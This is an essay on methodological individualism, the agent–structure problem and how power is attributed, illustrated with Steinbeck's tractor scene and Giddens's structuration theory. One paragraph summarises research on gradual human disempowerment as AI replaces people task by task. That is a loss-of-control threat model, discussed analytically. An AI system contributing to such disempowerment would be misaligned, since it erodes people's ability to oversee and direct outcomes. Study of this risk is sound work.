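# Methodological individualism and the agent–structure problem in attributing power

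## Power, agents and structures: what is in dispute

Social and political theorists disagree about what can have power. Some hold that only agents have it, meaning people and groups organised well enough to make decisions. Others hold that social arrangements such as property law, labour markets or the customary roles of men and women also limit what people can do, and that some of these limits count as power even when nobody in particular imposes them. The answer affects whom people blame for a harm, what they try to change to end it, and how anyone could measure the power a person has or has lost. The dispute overlaps with one about methodological individualism, the doctrine that explanations of social phenomena must rest on the actions and attitudes of individuals.

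In chapter 5 of Steinbeck's *The Grapes of Wrath* (1939), a tenant farmer tries to find out who is ruining him. His family lost its land to a bank through debt, and a man on a tractor has come to plough through the dooryard and, if necessary, the house. The farmer threatens to shoot the driver, who is the son of a man he knows. The driver answers that he has children to feed on three dollars a day, and that if he is shot, another driver will knock the house down long before the farmer is hanged. He says his orders come from the bank, so the farmer proposes to go after its president and directors. But the driver has heard that the bank has its own orders from "the East" to make the land show a profit or close, and he says there may be "nobody to shoot". The farmer replies that men made his trouble, unlike lightning or an earthquake, so it can be changed, but the driver goes ahead and knocks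 off a corner of the house.

*The Grapes of Wrath* supports two readings of the driver's answer. Earlier in the chapter, the owners' representatives tell the tenants that every man in the bank hates what it does, "and yet the bank does it", which suggests that there is no culprit to find. But Steinbeck also remarks that some of these men worshipped the arithmetic of profit because it spared them from thinking and feeling, and the driver knows about the East only from hearsay. Somebody there may well have signed an order. The farmer cannot tell from where he stands whether there is no culprit or only one he cannot find. Theorists of power disagree about how to distinguish the two cases and how much the difference matters.

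### Agents, structures and two senses of power

An agent is a person or organised group that can choose between courses of action. A shopper deciding between two loaves is an agent. So is the tractor driver, however limited his choices. He could climb down from the tractor and lose his wages. He also has some freedom to do more harm than ploughing, since he hints that he might earn a couple of dollars extra for an "accident" that caves in a house whose family has not left.

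A group agent is a group, such as a firm or a court, whose organisation lets it form and act on decisions of its own. Three appeal judges, for example, hear argument, vote by a fixed rule and issue a judgment that stands as the court's, even if one of them thinks it wrong. The motorists in a traffic jam also produce a result together that matters to all of them, but they are not a group agent because they have no procedure for deciding anything. Steinbeck's bank has directors, officers and a chain of command, which explains how it can do what each of its employees dislikes, much as the court can rule against the opinion of one of its judges.

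Structure is harder to define. Broadly, it means the lasting rules, positions, relations and distributions of resources within which agents act. A school's structure includes its timetable, its marking system, its budget, and the positions of teacher and pupil, all of which exist before new pupils arrive and remain after they leave. Theorists disagree about which of these kinds of things count as structure. In the dialogue *Nobody to Shoot?* (Hayward and Lukes 2008), Steven Lukes speaks of constraints and opportunities, together with roles and norms, while Clarissa Hayward puts more weight on durable expectations enforced by rewards and penalties. *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power* (Abizadeh 2025) starts from social relations that background rules, expectations and practices keep more or less stable. Someone who thinks of structure mainly as a distribution of resources will look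 for its effects in who owns what, while someone who thinks of it as shared expectation will look at what a landlord or a daughter believes is proper.

Power has no agreed definition either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* notes that many theorists regard it as an essentially contested concept, meaning that people keep disputing its correct use because the dispute involves their values. The entry adds that other theorists reject even that description. Most of the argument concerns two notions. "Power to" is the ability to bring about outcomes. For example, a woman with a car and a licence has the power to reach a hospital at night. "Power over" is the ability to affect or limit what others do, want or get. The woman's employer, who can put her on the night shift, has power over her.

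Whether "power to" or "power over" is more basic remains open. In *The Grammar of Social Power*, Abizadeh (2021) describes two rival camps. One reduces all social power to power over others, and the other reduces power over to a special case of the power to effect outcomes. In *'Power to' and 'Power over'*, Pansardi (2011) rejects the choice and argues that both phrases describe aspects of a single thing, since even power to depends on social relations. The woman's night drive partly supports Pansardi's view, because she can make it thanks to the state issuing her a licence and other drivers keeping to their side of the road.

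Writers also disagree about how broadly to define "power over". The article *Conversation analysis and power* ties it to conflict and reports that most people use it as a synonym for domination. *Reconceptualizing solidarity as power from below*, which borrows its definitions from the feminist theorist Amy Allen, allows that "power over" can be harmless, as when a parent holds a child back from the kerb, and that people can constrain others without intending to. If unintended constraint counts as "power over", much of what looks like the pressure of circumstances is the diffuse power of some people over others. If it doesn't, that pressure belongs in another category, which a theorist who recognises only "power over" lacks.

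A person can also lose "power to" without anybody gaining "power over" them. Suppose each family in a valley stops speaking the local language to its children because the national language offers better jobs. Forty years later, an old woman who speaks only the local language can no longer buy a train ticket or follow what her doctor tells her. She has lost these abilities, but her neighbours have gained no power over her, and hardly any of them considered her when they switched languages.

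The phrase "structural power" causes further confusion because writers use it in three senses, which Abizadeh's 2025 article distinguishes: the power of structures themselves, the power of agents to shape structures, and the power an agent has because of a position within a structure. The bank's power to clear the land is structural in the last sense, because it depends on the law of property and on the sheriff who enforces it. That is compatible with the view that only agents have power. Abizadeh observes that almost all social power is structural in this broad sense, including the power to lift a boulder, which a person has partly because other people are not disposed to stop them. Abizadeh therefore reserves the term for cases where people get what they want because of their social position, without doing anything to bring it about. The dispute is about whether structures themselves, such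 as the law or the market, have power over the farmer or limit him in a way that counts as power.

### The agent–structure problem

The name "agent–structure problem" became common through international relations, the study of how states deal with one another. Writers in that field usually trace the discussion to Alexander Wendt's article *The agent-structure problem in international relations theory* (1987), which compared two schools that both described their theories as structural. Neorealists took states as given and treated the international system, which they reduced to the distribution of capabilities among states, as a constraint on states' choices. World-system theorists, who study capitalism as one global economy, held that the system generates the states. Wendt thought both schools had failed to see that states and the system make each other what they are, and he proposed an alternative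 adapted from structuration theory in sociology.

The agent–structure problem is older than Wendt's article. Wendt put the name in quotation marks, gave "micro-macro" problem as an equivalent, and remarked in a note that work on it had recently become a cottage industry, with examples from geography, sociology, social history and Marxist theory.

Structures last only as long as agents keep acting in certain ways; if everyone refused to accept money, it would stop being money. Yet agents act as they do, and to some extent are who they are, because of structures they did not choose. Nobody can be a tenant or a creditor without rules that define tenancy and debt. If each depends on the other, anyone who begins an explanation with agents has already assumed some structure, and anyone who begins with structure has assumed agents who keep it going. The agent–structure problem is to say what each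 contributes and whether either has priority.

The same thing can also be both an agent and a structure. Wendt treated the state as an agent, arguing that the state system makes states into units that choose and are responsible for their actions, but he added that the same state is a structure of authority for the officials who work inside it. Steinbeck's bank is an opponent to the farmer it has decided to evict, but for the driver it is more like a set of positions and wages he must fit into if his children are to have shoes. Anyone who calls something a structure therefore has to say for whom it is one.

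Some scholars think the dispute is badly framed. *Agents, Structures, Narratives*, a review article about the debate in international relations, calls it increasingly confused and fruitless, and proposes sorting causes into mechanistic, volitional and coincidental ones instead. This scheme handles much of the farm example. Drought and exhausted soil are mechanistic causes, the order to clear the land is volitional, and it was a coincidence that the crops failed in a year when the family had to borrow. The requirement that the bank show a profit or close is harder to classify. People's choices keep it in force, but no one in the story seems free to suspend it, and the word "structure" was meant to describe causes of that sort.

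### The bearer, the source and the explanation

Arguments about power and structure often go wrong because they treat three questions as one. The first is who bears the power or the loss, meaning the person or group whose power is being assessed. The second is what limits what the bearer can do. The third is whether to explain the outcome by the actions and attitudes of particular individuals, or by features of the structure that would have produced much the same result with other individuals in it.

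The bearers of power are easy to identify in the farmer's case, because he and his family lose the power to grow food and to live in a house he built himself. Even a theorist who thinks that structures have powers of their own can agree that this loss falls on particular people. Hayward and Lukes largely agree about who is subject to power, and say they disagree about its sources.

The driver's answers lead the farmer in circles when he looks for the source of the loss. The driver is one candidate, but removing him would change nothing, because another man would take his seat. The bank is a better candidate, since it is a group agent and it gave the order. But if the driver has heard correctly, the bank would close unless it did something of the kind, and it is under pressure from creditors or owners who may be under pressure themselves. Someone who follows this chain may reasonably conclude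 that the source is a structure, consisting of the law that lets lenders take land and a cotton trade in which one man on a tractor replaces twelve or fourteen families. On that view, an individual bears the loss and a structure is its source. These claims are compatible, because the fact that only people go hungry doesn't show that only people can cause hunger.

Neither answer settles how to explain the eviction. The driver's remark about his replacement is in effect a small structural explanation, since the outcome would be the same with a different man. A methodological individualist can accept this fact but explain it through individuals: the next driver would also need his three dollars a day, and the cotton trade consists of many such people and their decisions. An individualist may still say that the farmer faces a structural constraint, as long as "structure" is shorthand for what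 a great many others do and expect. How fully that shorthand can be spelled out depends on the version of individualism. Conversely, a historian might name the bank's president as the source of the eviction, since he signed the order, but explain his signature structurally, because the bank would have dismissed any president who refused.

The farmer's last speech understandably mixes the questions. He reasons that since men made his trouble, it can be changed. That may be true, but it does not give him the name he asked for. People can jointly create a constraint, and be able to undo it together, without any one of them being its source. The reverse mistake is just as common, and more convenient for those who gain by it. It is to conclude that because nobody intended the outcome, nobody has lost any power worth discussing.

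Agentless disempowerment tests all these distinctions. It is a loss of people's power that no agent intends, directs or could have prevented alone. This definition is strict because group agents count as agents. The farmer's eviction does not meet it, because a bank directed the clearance. The displacement of tenant farming across a region comes closer, but it would not qualify if a legislature could have halted foreclosures by itself. The valley that gave up its language may come closer still, if no government or school could have kept the language alive by itself.

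Some artificial intelligence researchers expect a loss of this kind on a far larger scale. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes as AI replaces them in one task after another, even without a coordinated attempt to seize power. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) attributes such a loss to accumulated local decisions to delegate, many of them rational, in a humanity that has no defined seat of authority. A measure that scores what one specified agent can do, taking everyone else's conduct as given, may not show alarming growth in any agent's power, because no agent has seized power. It may also miss part of the loss if people can no longer do something they could do only together, and the measure calculates a population's power solely from its members' scores. Heitzig and Potham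 (2026) require this method of calculation in an axiom named "Individualism" in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*.

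## What methodological individualism claims

Methodological individualists agree that events such as a strike or a fall in the price of wheat must be explained through individuals, but they disagree about what this requires. Some would exclude every mention of firms, classes or institutions from a finished explanation. Others allow such mentions if the social scientist can show how an institution affects particular people and what those people then do. According to the philosopher Jeroen Van Bouwel, the discussion was especially lively around 1900, in the 1950s, and in the 1980s and 1990s.

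### From Weber to Elster

The economist Joseph Schumpeter coined the phrase "methodological individualism" in 1908. According to Hodgson's *Meanings of Methodological Individualism* (2007), he wanted only to mark off pure economic theory, which takes people's wants as given and leaves other disciplines to explain where they come from. Schumpeter used a separate name, "sociological individualism", for the view that all social phenomena resolve into the decisions and actions of individuals, which he thought untenable as a theory of the social process. Many people who now call themselves methodological individualists hold something close to that view.

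According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism*, the theory behind the phrase came from Schumpeter's teacher, the sociologist Max Weber. Weber did not object to saying that a state has plans or a company suffers losses, but he thought sociologists must treat such bodies as "solely the resultants and modes of organization" of what particular persons do, because only persons act in ways that an observer can understand from the actor's point of view. Apologising for a cough, for example, is action because the person has a reason for it that they could put into words, whereas the cough itself is behaviour. To understand the larger patterns that lending, striking or praying make up, one has to know why people do these things. Only individuals have such reasons, so an explanation based on reasons has to be given in terms of individuals.

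Weber did not suppose that reasons form outside society, and he could accept that a Calvinist's motives make sense only in a particular kind of society. This separates him from atomists such as Thomas Hobbes, who in the seventeenth century proposed to consider men as if they had sprung out of the earth like mushrooms, fully grown and without ties to one another. An atomist needs a psychology that is complete before any two people meet.

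The economist Friedrich Hayek kept Weber's reasoning and stressed results that nobody plans. On his view, understanding why wheat gets more expensive after an early frost requires seeing that sellers with small harvests compete less hard on price and buyers compete harder. Hayek's best-known example is a path through a wood. The first walker picks the easiest way and leaves it slightly easier, so the next walker tends to follow, and eventually they have made a path that none of them designed. An individualist can therefore explain an outcome without finding anybody who wanted it.

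The philosopher of science Karl Popper took up the doctrine in the 1940s. He kept Weber's rule but not Weber's reason for it, because he denied that understanding has a special place in social science, which in his view looks for causes just as natural science does. Popper's student J. W. N. Watkins then wrote the version that most critics have attacked, which Lukes (1968) quotes at length in *Methodological Individualism Reconsidered*. Watkins allowed that an economist may explain inflation by full employment, but he called such an explanation "half-way". A "rock-bottom" explanation deduces the phenomenon from statements about the dispositions, beliefs, resources and relations of individuals, who may be anonymous and merely typical. Watkins did not say that half-way explanations are false, which weakens his case for making rock-bottom explanation a rule. Lars Udehn, a historian of the doctrine,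 objected that being able to explain something through individuals does not mean that one should.

In the 1980s the social theorist Jon Elster revived the doctrine within Marxism. He criticized theorists who attributed aims to classes, or who explained an institution by its function without showing how serving that function keeps the institution going. In 1985 he defined methodological individualism as the view that all social phenomena can in principle be explained solely in terms of individuals and their properties, goals, beliefs and actions. In 1989, as quoted in *Methodological individualism today* (2012), he called "the individual human action" the elementary unit of social life. By 2007 he allowed that, in practice, social scientists could refer to households, firms and nations as shorthand, or as a second best when they lack the data or theory to do better.

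Many individualists now hold a weaker view than Elster's definition. They accept claims that one social fact caused another, provided the claims come with microfoundations, meaning an account of how the cause worked through individuals. The sociologist James Coleman drew such accounts in the shape of a boat, with a line running down from a social fact to people's beliefs and opportunities, across to their actions, and up to another social fact. In a stock example, the Protestant ethic gave people certain values, which led them into new kinds of economic conduct, and that conduct brought about capitalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences* adds that these accounts standardly describe individuals by their roles, so they may refer to someone as a banker or a bishop.

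Opponents, whom philosophers call holists, think that some explanations need no such supplement. Van Bouwel's example is why the French Revolution broke out in 1789 and not in 1750. In 1789, unlike in 1750, the French state was economically weak, after its spending on the American war and under growing competition from England. Van Bouwel holds that this answers the question completely, and that adding an account of who came to believe what would not improve it. Holists also ask why explanation should stop at individuals, since a neuroscientist could ask for a further explanation of every belief and desire.

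Individualists who follow Weber argue that explanations can stop at rational action because it is intelligible in itself. Ylikoski (2017) rejects this argument in *Methodological Individualism* because an explanation's premises must be true but need not be explained, and because some mechanisms that matter in social science involve no intentions. He prefers the weak doctrine, which holds that social properties can legitimately explain things as long as they have satisfactory microfoundations. He thinks most critics of individualism could accept this too, if "microfoundations" is not taken to mean reduction.

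### What exists and what explains

Ontological individualism is the view that society consists only of individuals, their properties and their relations. One can hold it without having a view on how to explain anything, but individualists have often conflated it with methodological individualism. Under the heading of methodological individualism, the economist Ludwig von Mises wrote that "the hangman, not the state, executes a criminal", which is a claim about who does what in the world. Watkins began his statement of the principle by calling individual people the ultimate constituents of the social world, then moved on to rock-bottom explanations as if the one followed from the other.

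Lukes calls the harmless part of methodological individualism "Truistic Social Atomism". Groups consist of people, institutions consist of people plus rules and roles, and people fill the roles and follow or break the rules. Nobody disputes this, but it doesn't show that facts about individuals explain everything else. For example, an army can't exist without soldiers, but people with rifles are soldiers only if there is an army, and any explanation of why a soldier salutes has to mention the army.

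Lukes also distinguishes methodological individualism from the claims that a statement about an army means the same as some statement about its soldiers, that there can be no laws of society, and that society exists for the good of its members. An individualist about explanation can reject all three.

Most holists today accept something close to ontological individualism. The encyclopedia's entry on holism reports broad agreement among them that individuals and their properties, sometimes together with material objects, determine the social facts. Very few people still hold that nations or societies have powers of their own that override those of their members. A critic who argues that structures limit people is therefore not usually claiming that anything exists beyond people and their relations to one another.

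### Lukes's dilemma

Lukes's main objection in 1968 concerned a phrase that individualists had left vague. They wanted explanations in terms of "facts about individuals", and he asked what such a fact is. He listed four kinds of predicate, that is, four kinds of thing one can say of a person, in order of how much society each presupposes. With descriptive names in place of his numerals, they are these:

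| Kind of predicate | Lukes's examples | What it presupposes | An explanation of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily | genetic make-up, brain states | nothing about consciousness or society | the psychologist Hans Eysenck on political attitudes and the nervous system |
| Psychological | aggression, gratification, stimulus and response | consciousness, but no group or institution | Hobbes on appetites and aversions |
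| Minimally social | co-operation, power, esteem | a social context, but no particular institution | the sociologist George Homans on elementary social behaviour |
| Institutional | cashing cheques, saluting, voting | particular kinds of group or institution | most working historians and sociologists |

Lukes's list of things that can be said of individuals groups power with co-operation and esteem, because certain positions count as positions of power only in a social context. The list attributes power to individuals and does not support the idea that structures have it. But an individualist who wants purely psychological explanations cannot use the word "power" at all. Particular powers also presuppose specific institutions. A bank president's power to call in a farm loan makes no sense without banks, courts and a law of debt, so by Lukes's criterion it belongs with voting and cashing cheques.

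The dilemma starts from the choice of which predicates to allow in an explanation. People often explain behaviour by identifying what someone is doing. In an example Lukes borrows from the philosopher Maurice Mandelbaum, a Martian watches a man mark a piece of paper handed to him through iron bars, and is baffled until someone explains that the man is a bank teller certifying a withdrawal slip. An individualist who bans institutional predicates cannot give that explanation, because nobody can say what a teller is without mentioning a bank, or what a bank is without mentioning such things as contracts and legal tender.

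Lukes also considers explaining an event by deducing it from general laws and the circumstances, and the ban is no easier to defend for this kind of explanation. Nobody has found laws of the nervous system, or of drives that precede society, from which institutions follow. Homans thought that face-to-face behaviour is much the same among all mankind. Lukes replied that even if Homans was right, the differences between institutions and between societies would remain to be explained. An individualist who keeps the ban therefore rejects, without good reason, most of what counts as explanation in daily life and in sociology.

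If individualists allow institutional predicates, nearly every ordinary explanation qualifies as individualist, and the doctrine becomes "a futile linguistic purism" that lets us mention the bank teller but not the bank. There are no tellers without banks, so the social facts remain, "swept under the carpet". Lukes concluded that the doctrine is implausible if it excludes social predicates and pointless if it admits them.

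Anyone who holds the view Lukes described will find the dilemma hard to escape, but it is doubtful that many people held it. In *Methodological Individualism, Naive Reductionism and Social Facts*, a discussion with Lukes for *The Palgrave Handbook of Methodological Individualism*, Nathalie Bulle and Francesco Di Iorio point out that Weber and the economist Carl Menger used social predicates extensively. On their reading, Weber and Menger opposed instead the picture of people as puppets of society or history. Lukes agreed that neither wanted to eliminate social predicates.

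By then Lukes had narrowed his argument. In 2006 he distinguished three variants of methodological individualism and said that his old definition fitted only one, the ban on social predicates. He thought the second, reducing laws about social wholes to laws about individuals, was probably impossible. He found the third, the demand for microfoundations, much more defensible, because its advocates can accept that society shapes what people want and believe. He still complained that they relied too much on rational choice theory, which treats individuals as abstract and unchanging. In the Palgrave discussion he withdrew the suggestion that they must rely on it, and no longer insisted on a sharp distinction between Elster's version and the classical one.

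Lukes also told Bulle and Di Iorio that he values microfoundations because they guard against the habit of describing classes, cultures or power relations as if they were human agents. But he thinks that Mises, Hayek and Popper largely missed the influence of structure on individuals, and on this point he sides with the sociologist Émile Durkheim. People experience a moral norm as something external that constrains them and will outlast them, even though it exists only within people. An individualist can explain how interaction produced the norm without describing what it is like to be subject to it.

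### Relations between individuals

Hodgson reaches a similar conclusion from economics. He complains that individualists rarely say whether they want to explain social phenomena in terms of individuals alone, or individuals plus the relations between them. He also maintains that nobody has yet explained a social phenomenon in terms of individuals alone. He calls this claim a "folk theorem" because it rests on argument and the lack of any counterexample, not on a formal proof.

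The most likely counterexamples are theories of the social contract and the economic theory of general equilibrium, in which buyers and sellers settle on a set of prices. Hodgson finds relations between individuals in both. Traders have to communicate about prices or quantities, which requires a language, and a language is a system of rules. Exchanging goods transfers property rights, which requires further rules and some means of enforcing them. Game theorists who explain an institution as the outcome of a game assume rules for that game. If they explain those rules as the outcome of an earlier game, that game had rules too, so however far back they go, they never reach isolated individuals.

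Individuals plus relations make a workable basis for explanation, but Hodgson thinks "methodological individualism" is then the wrong name. Social theorists typically define structures as sets of relations between individuals, so individuals plus relations amounts to individuals plus structures, and one might as well call the doctrine methodological structuralism.

Ylikoski suggests individualists would answer that Hodgson thinks too highly of social theorists, many of whom write about structures, mentalities and discourses without saying how these connect to particular people. That is a fair defence of individualism as a habit of asking awkward questions, but it doesn't answer Hodgson's point about the name.

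Ylikoski largely agrees with critics who doubt that game theory is a good example of individualism, though it is often cited as one. Game theorists give their players a simple, standardised psychology and learn most by varying the rules, so much of the explanation comes from structures and institutions. Economists and political scientists also treat firms, households and states as players, and individualists don't object as long as they understand roughly how such bodies work through their members. Ylikoski concludes that individualists' real concern is agency.

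### One social fact, many arrangements of individuals

Another argument against reduction starts from ontological individualism. A football club depends on people with certain beliefs and relations, and it cannot become a golf club unless something about them changes. Philosophers say that the club "supervenes" on the individuals, meaning that the social facts cannot differ unless the individual facts do. But the individual facts can differ while the social facts stay the same. If new members replaced all the old ones, it would still be a football club. Likewise, many different arrangements of people, beliefs and relations could make up a church, a revolution or a bureaucracy, which philosophers call multiple realisation. If multiple realisation is common, no single description of individuals corresponds to the word "church", and nobody can translate a law about churches term by term into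 a law about individuals.

List and Spiekermann (2013), in *Methodological Individualism and Holism in Political Science*, use multiple realisation to decide when a social scientist needs a holist explanation. They grant that political phenomena result from the attitudes and behaviour of individuals. They combine this with the view that a cause is whatever systematically makes a difference to the effect, meaning that the effect occurs when the cause is present and, other things being equal, does not occur when it is absent.

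Suppose a particular arrangement of individuals, I, realises a social property S on one occasion, and an effect E follows. If S would have led to E even when realised by other individuals, or by the same ones arranged differently, then S makes the difference rather than I, because E would not have happened without S but could easily have happened without I. In such cases List and Spiekermann count S as the cause, and an explanation has to mention it. Where the outcome depends on the details of the particular arrangement, an individualist explanation is enough.

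List and Spiekermann offer the failed Copenhagen climate summit as an informal illustration. They suggest that it failed at least partly because there were so many parties and no common interest, and that it would still have failed with somewhat different people negotiating. Steinbeck's tractor driver reasons similarly when he predicts that another man will take his seat. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit had earlier made a related point about information. Someone who learns that rising unemployment led to more crime learns that others would have turned to crime if these particular people had not, which they would not learn from a list of the actual offenders and their frustrations.

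Bulle and Di Iorio reply that individualists explain a market by typical actors in typical situations, such as Weber's Calvinist entrepreneur, and never set out to reduce it to the biographies of its traders. A type covers many possible arrangements of real people. Lukes, who had used multiple realisation against individualism in 2006, told them he was very sympathetic to this reply. The reply also works rather well for Copenhagen. "Many parties and no common interest" describes how many agents there were and what they wanted, so an individualist who allows relations and typical agents can claim it as an individualist explanation.

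Ylikoski adds that nobody can say whether social properties are multiply realised by individual ones until both sides agree which properties are social and which are individual, and they haven't agreed. An individualist may also distinguish causing from explaining, and hold that even if S made the difference to E, nobody has explained E until they have shown how S worked through people.

Appealing to types, however, is a concession by the individualist. The typical trader or delegate is whoever occupies a given position, and the explanation holds for any occupant. List and Spiekermann could accept almost all of that. The remaining disagreement is mostly about vocabulary and whether an explanation may leave out the mechanism.

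### From individualism to power

Methodological individualists can argue that all power is the power of individuals, because only individuals act and power is a capacity to bring about outcomes by acting. If the argument is sound, a theorist who writes that the law of property has power over a tenant is speaking loosely and ought to name the people whose power it is.

The argument depends little on methodological individualism. The premise that only individuals act is the claim Mises made about the hangman, and someone could accept that premise and still explain the number of executions by the penal code. Conversely, a social scientist who insists on microfoundations can treat a firm as an agent.

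Taken strictly, the premise is also doubtful. The hangman pulls the lever, but the act is an execution only because a court has passed sentence. No hangman can pass sentence, and neither can a single judge if the court decides by vote. Weber would have kept the premise, since he held that only individual persons count as agents whose conduct we can understand. Individualists who treat firms and states as players in their games have already abandoned it in its strict form. They can repair it by replacing "individuals" with "agents", including group agents. The conclusion then becomes that all power belongs to agents, so markets and laws still have none.

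The argument depends more on its definition of power than on its view of explanation. If power is by definition a capacity to bring things about by acting, then structures have none, because they cannot act. Theorists who believe that structures have power will reject this definition, but even those who don't believe it have reason to doubt the definition. One reason comes from Abizadeh's cases of structural power, in which people get their way without acting. Imagine a landlord whose tenants never complain about the damp because they fear a rent increase he has never considered. An individualist can say that his power consists in what he could do if they complained. But if he were in a coma, and so unable to act, the tenants would be just as quiet as long as they hadn't heard.

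A wider definition of power creates a different problem. If whatever limits people has power over them, then property law has power over them, and so do mountains and bad weather. Anyone who wants to count the law but not the weather needs a reason to distinguish them. Steinbeck's farmer offered the start of one when he said that men had made his trouble and that it could be changed.

Even if both premises are true, they do not show that every power belongs to a single person. Four musicians can perform a quartet in harmony, but none of them can do it alone. Hodgson points out that anyone who becomes prime minister or production manager acquires powers from the position's relations to other people and positions. When she leaves, those powers pass to her successor. Critical realists call such powers emergent and take them as evidence that social wholes have causal powers. An individualist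 can answer that they are still powers of the individuals who stand in the right relations. The premises are compatible with either description.

It is a worse mistake to infer that whenever somebody loses power, somebody else's power is responsible, and Watkins did not make it. In a note to his defence of the doctrine, he agreed that social obstacles frustrate individuals and occasionally destroy them. He denied that irreducible laws of society or history ever carry anyone along, and insisted only that the obstacles, physical things aside, consist of other people and their "habits, inertia, loyalties, rivalries and so on". But a person's inertia can stand in someone's way without being an exercise of power.

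A variation on Hayek's example of the path is a case of this kind. Suppose an inn stands on the old track through the wood, and walkers, each looking for easier ground, wear a new path half a mile away. After a few years the innkeeper can no longer make a living there. Every step is an action that somebody took for an understandable reason, so the explanation would have satisfied both Weber and Elster. Yet no walker directed the change, the walkers are not a group agent, and if nobody had the right to close the new path, no one person could have prevented the loss. A methodological individualist can accept all this and still say that the innkeeper has lost power. Denying it would require the further claim that people lose power only when an agent takes it from them, and no version of the doctrine from Weber to Elster includes that claim.

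## Giddens: structure as rules and resources that agents use

The British sociologist Anthony Giddens rejected the separation between people and structures that individualists and holists usually assume when they argue over which of the two explains an event. In *The Constitution of Society*, Giddens (1984) criticised functionalists and structuralists for putting the social whole before the people in it, and interpretative sociologists for treating society as something people can mould at will. He proposed that social scientists should start from practices that people repeat across long stretches of time and space, such as paying rent or clocking in for work. The theory of structuration is his account of how people keep such practices going.

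### Rules, resources and systems

Giddens holds that all social structure exists only in the practices that draw on it and as "memory traces" in the people who know how to carry those practices on. In this model, structure is like grammar. Social scientists often picture it instead as the girders of a building, which stand whether or not anyone is inside. A woman who asks for a stamp in English uses rules that she did not invent and mostly could not state. Without intending to, she also helps in a very small way to keep the language in existence, because its rules exist only in what speakers say and in what they remember of how to say it.

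Structure in this sense consists of rules and resources. A rule, for Giddens, is a procedure that people can apply in many situations, including new ones. Written laws are a special case. Most rules are more like those for taking turns in a conversation, which nearly everyone can follow but few can put into words. Rules help determine what things mean and what conduct people will punish. The rule for checkmate, for example, partly defines chess, and others will soon refuse to play against someone who ignores it.

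Giddens divides resources into two kinds. Allocative resources give people command over things, such as land, machines or stocks of grain. Authoritative resources give them command over other people, as an officer's rank does, and don't require ownership. A prison governor, for example, can command prisoners without owning the prison. The sociologist Thompson points out in *La teoría de la estructuración* (1988, the Spanish translation of a 1984 essay) that the distinction gave Giddens an objection to Marxists who trace domination to property and pay little attention to authority.

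For Giddens, a social system is the set of regular relations between people that results when they repeatedly use rules and resources. A hospital's weekly round of admissions, shifts and handovers belongs to a system, which has structure but is not itself a structure. Much of what other theorists call structure, including the relations between individuals that Hodgson had in mind, is therefore "system" in Giddens's vocabulary.

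Giddens calls this connection the duality of structure, meaning that structure is both the medium and the outcome of the practices it organises. People can act only by drawing on rules and resources, and doing so keeps those rules and resources in existence. Structure therefore enables people as well as constraining them. Grammar limits how the woman at the post office can order her words, but it also lets the clerk understand that she wants a stamp.

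### One morning in a bottling plant

Suppose a bottling plant requires all workers to clock in at 8.00, a rule Giddens uses as an example. One Monday a fitter clocks in at 8.20. The supervisor tells him she is docking half an hour's pay. He complains about the bus and goes to his machine.

Both of them needed rules to make sense of this exchange. Twenty past eight counts as late only because of the clocking-in rule, and the supervisor's remark counts as a penalty rather than a joke or an insult because both know what a supervisor is. She also used resources. Her right to dock his pay is an authoritative resource, and the control of wages and machines that she exercises for the firm is an allocative one. The fitter has resources too, since he is the only person on the shift who can clear a jam in the capping machine. That may be why she docked him half an hour instead of sending him home.

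By half past eight they have reproduced the firm's hierarchy, although neither set out to. She wanted the line to start, and he wanted to keep his job. Two apprentices who watched now know better what supervisors can do, the payroll clerk will process the deduction by Friday, and the fitter will probably catch an earlier bus. In Giddens's terms, the unintended consequences of Monday's actions have become unacknowledged conditions for what people do on Tuesday.

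People can also change a structure while using it. If the supervisor lets lateness pass for several months, the rule will lapse even if the notice stays on the wall, and a successor who tries to enforce it will meet resentment. Managers may also study the lateness figures and redesign the shifts. Giddens distinguishes this deliberate kind of reproduction from the unplanned kind. The hierarchy would disappear without employees, although it doesn't depend on any particular one.

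Giddens admits that the comparison with language is limited. English speakers share roughly the same rules, but members of a society may not share its structural properties in this way. The supervisor and the fitter both know that she can dock his pay, but only she can do it.

### Power as the capacity to make a difference

Giddens defines agency by what people can do, not what they intend. An agent is someone who "could, at any phase in a given sequence of conduct, have acted differently". In one of his examples, a submarine officer trying to change course pulls the wrong lever and sinks the *Bismarck*. The officer still sank the ship, even though he didn't mean to. Someone who lost all ability to make a difference to events would no longer be an agent.

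Power in its widest sense is this ability to make a difference, which Giddens calls transformative capacity. Every agent therefore has some power, and in *Power, the dialectic of control and class structuration* (1982) he insisted that the link between power and action is logical, not merely contingent. Transformative capacity is a version of "power to". "Power over" is closer to what Giddens calls control, which he defines in *Structuration Theory, Empirical Research and Social Critique* (1984) as the capability of some actors to influence the circumstances in which others act.

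He set this account against two others. Many writers define power as the capacity to get the outcomes one wants, which leaves out the submarine officer. Others, among whom he counts the sociologist Talcott Parsons and the philosopher Michel Foucault, treat power as above all a property of society. For Giddens, resources are the means through which agents exercise power, and they have no effect until someone uses them. A wage fund, for example, disciplines no one by itself. But without the wage fund, the machines and a shared understanding of what a supervisor is, the woman on the factory floor would have no means of disciplining workers beyond shouting.

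Giddens can therefore agree with individualists that all power belongs to agents and that structures have none of their own. But he also holds that agents have power only by using structures. He disagrees with any individualist who hopes to describe the supervisor's power without mentioning the rules and resources she uses, because her power consists almost entirely of her ability to use them.

The fitter's skill with the capping machine illustrates what Giddens calls the dialectic of control. He argues that every relation of dependence gives subordinates some resources with which they can influence their superiors. For example, workers in a dispute can bring their workplace almost to a halt by "working to rule", doing exactly what their contracts require. *Giddens à la Carte?* (den Hond, Boersma and colleagues, 2012), a review of how management researchers have used his theory, describes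 research on people who work at home, which found that their capacity to change their surroundings altered how employers could control them. Giddens writes that the use subordinates can make of their resources varies a great deal from one setting to another, and he doesn't suggest that the two sides are evenly matched.

Giddens also describes results that nobody wanted or controlled, which he calls "everyone's doing and no one's". In one example, five-pence and ten-pence pieces are scattered at random over a chessboard, and someone moves each piece until at least half of its neighbours are of its own kind. The pieces end up sharply segregated. The same can happen in a city where people feel no hostility towards another ethnic group but don't want to be in a minority on their own street.

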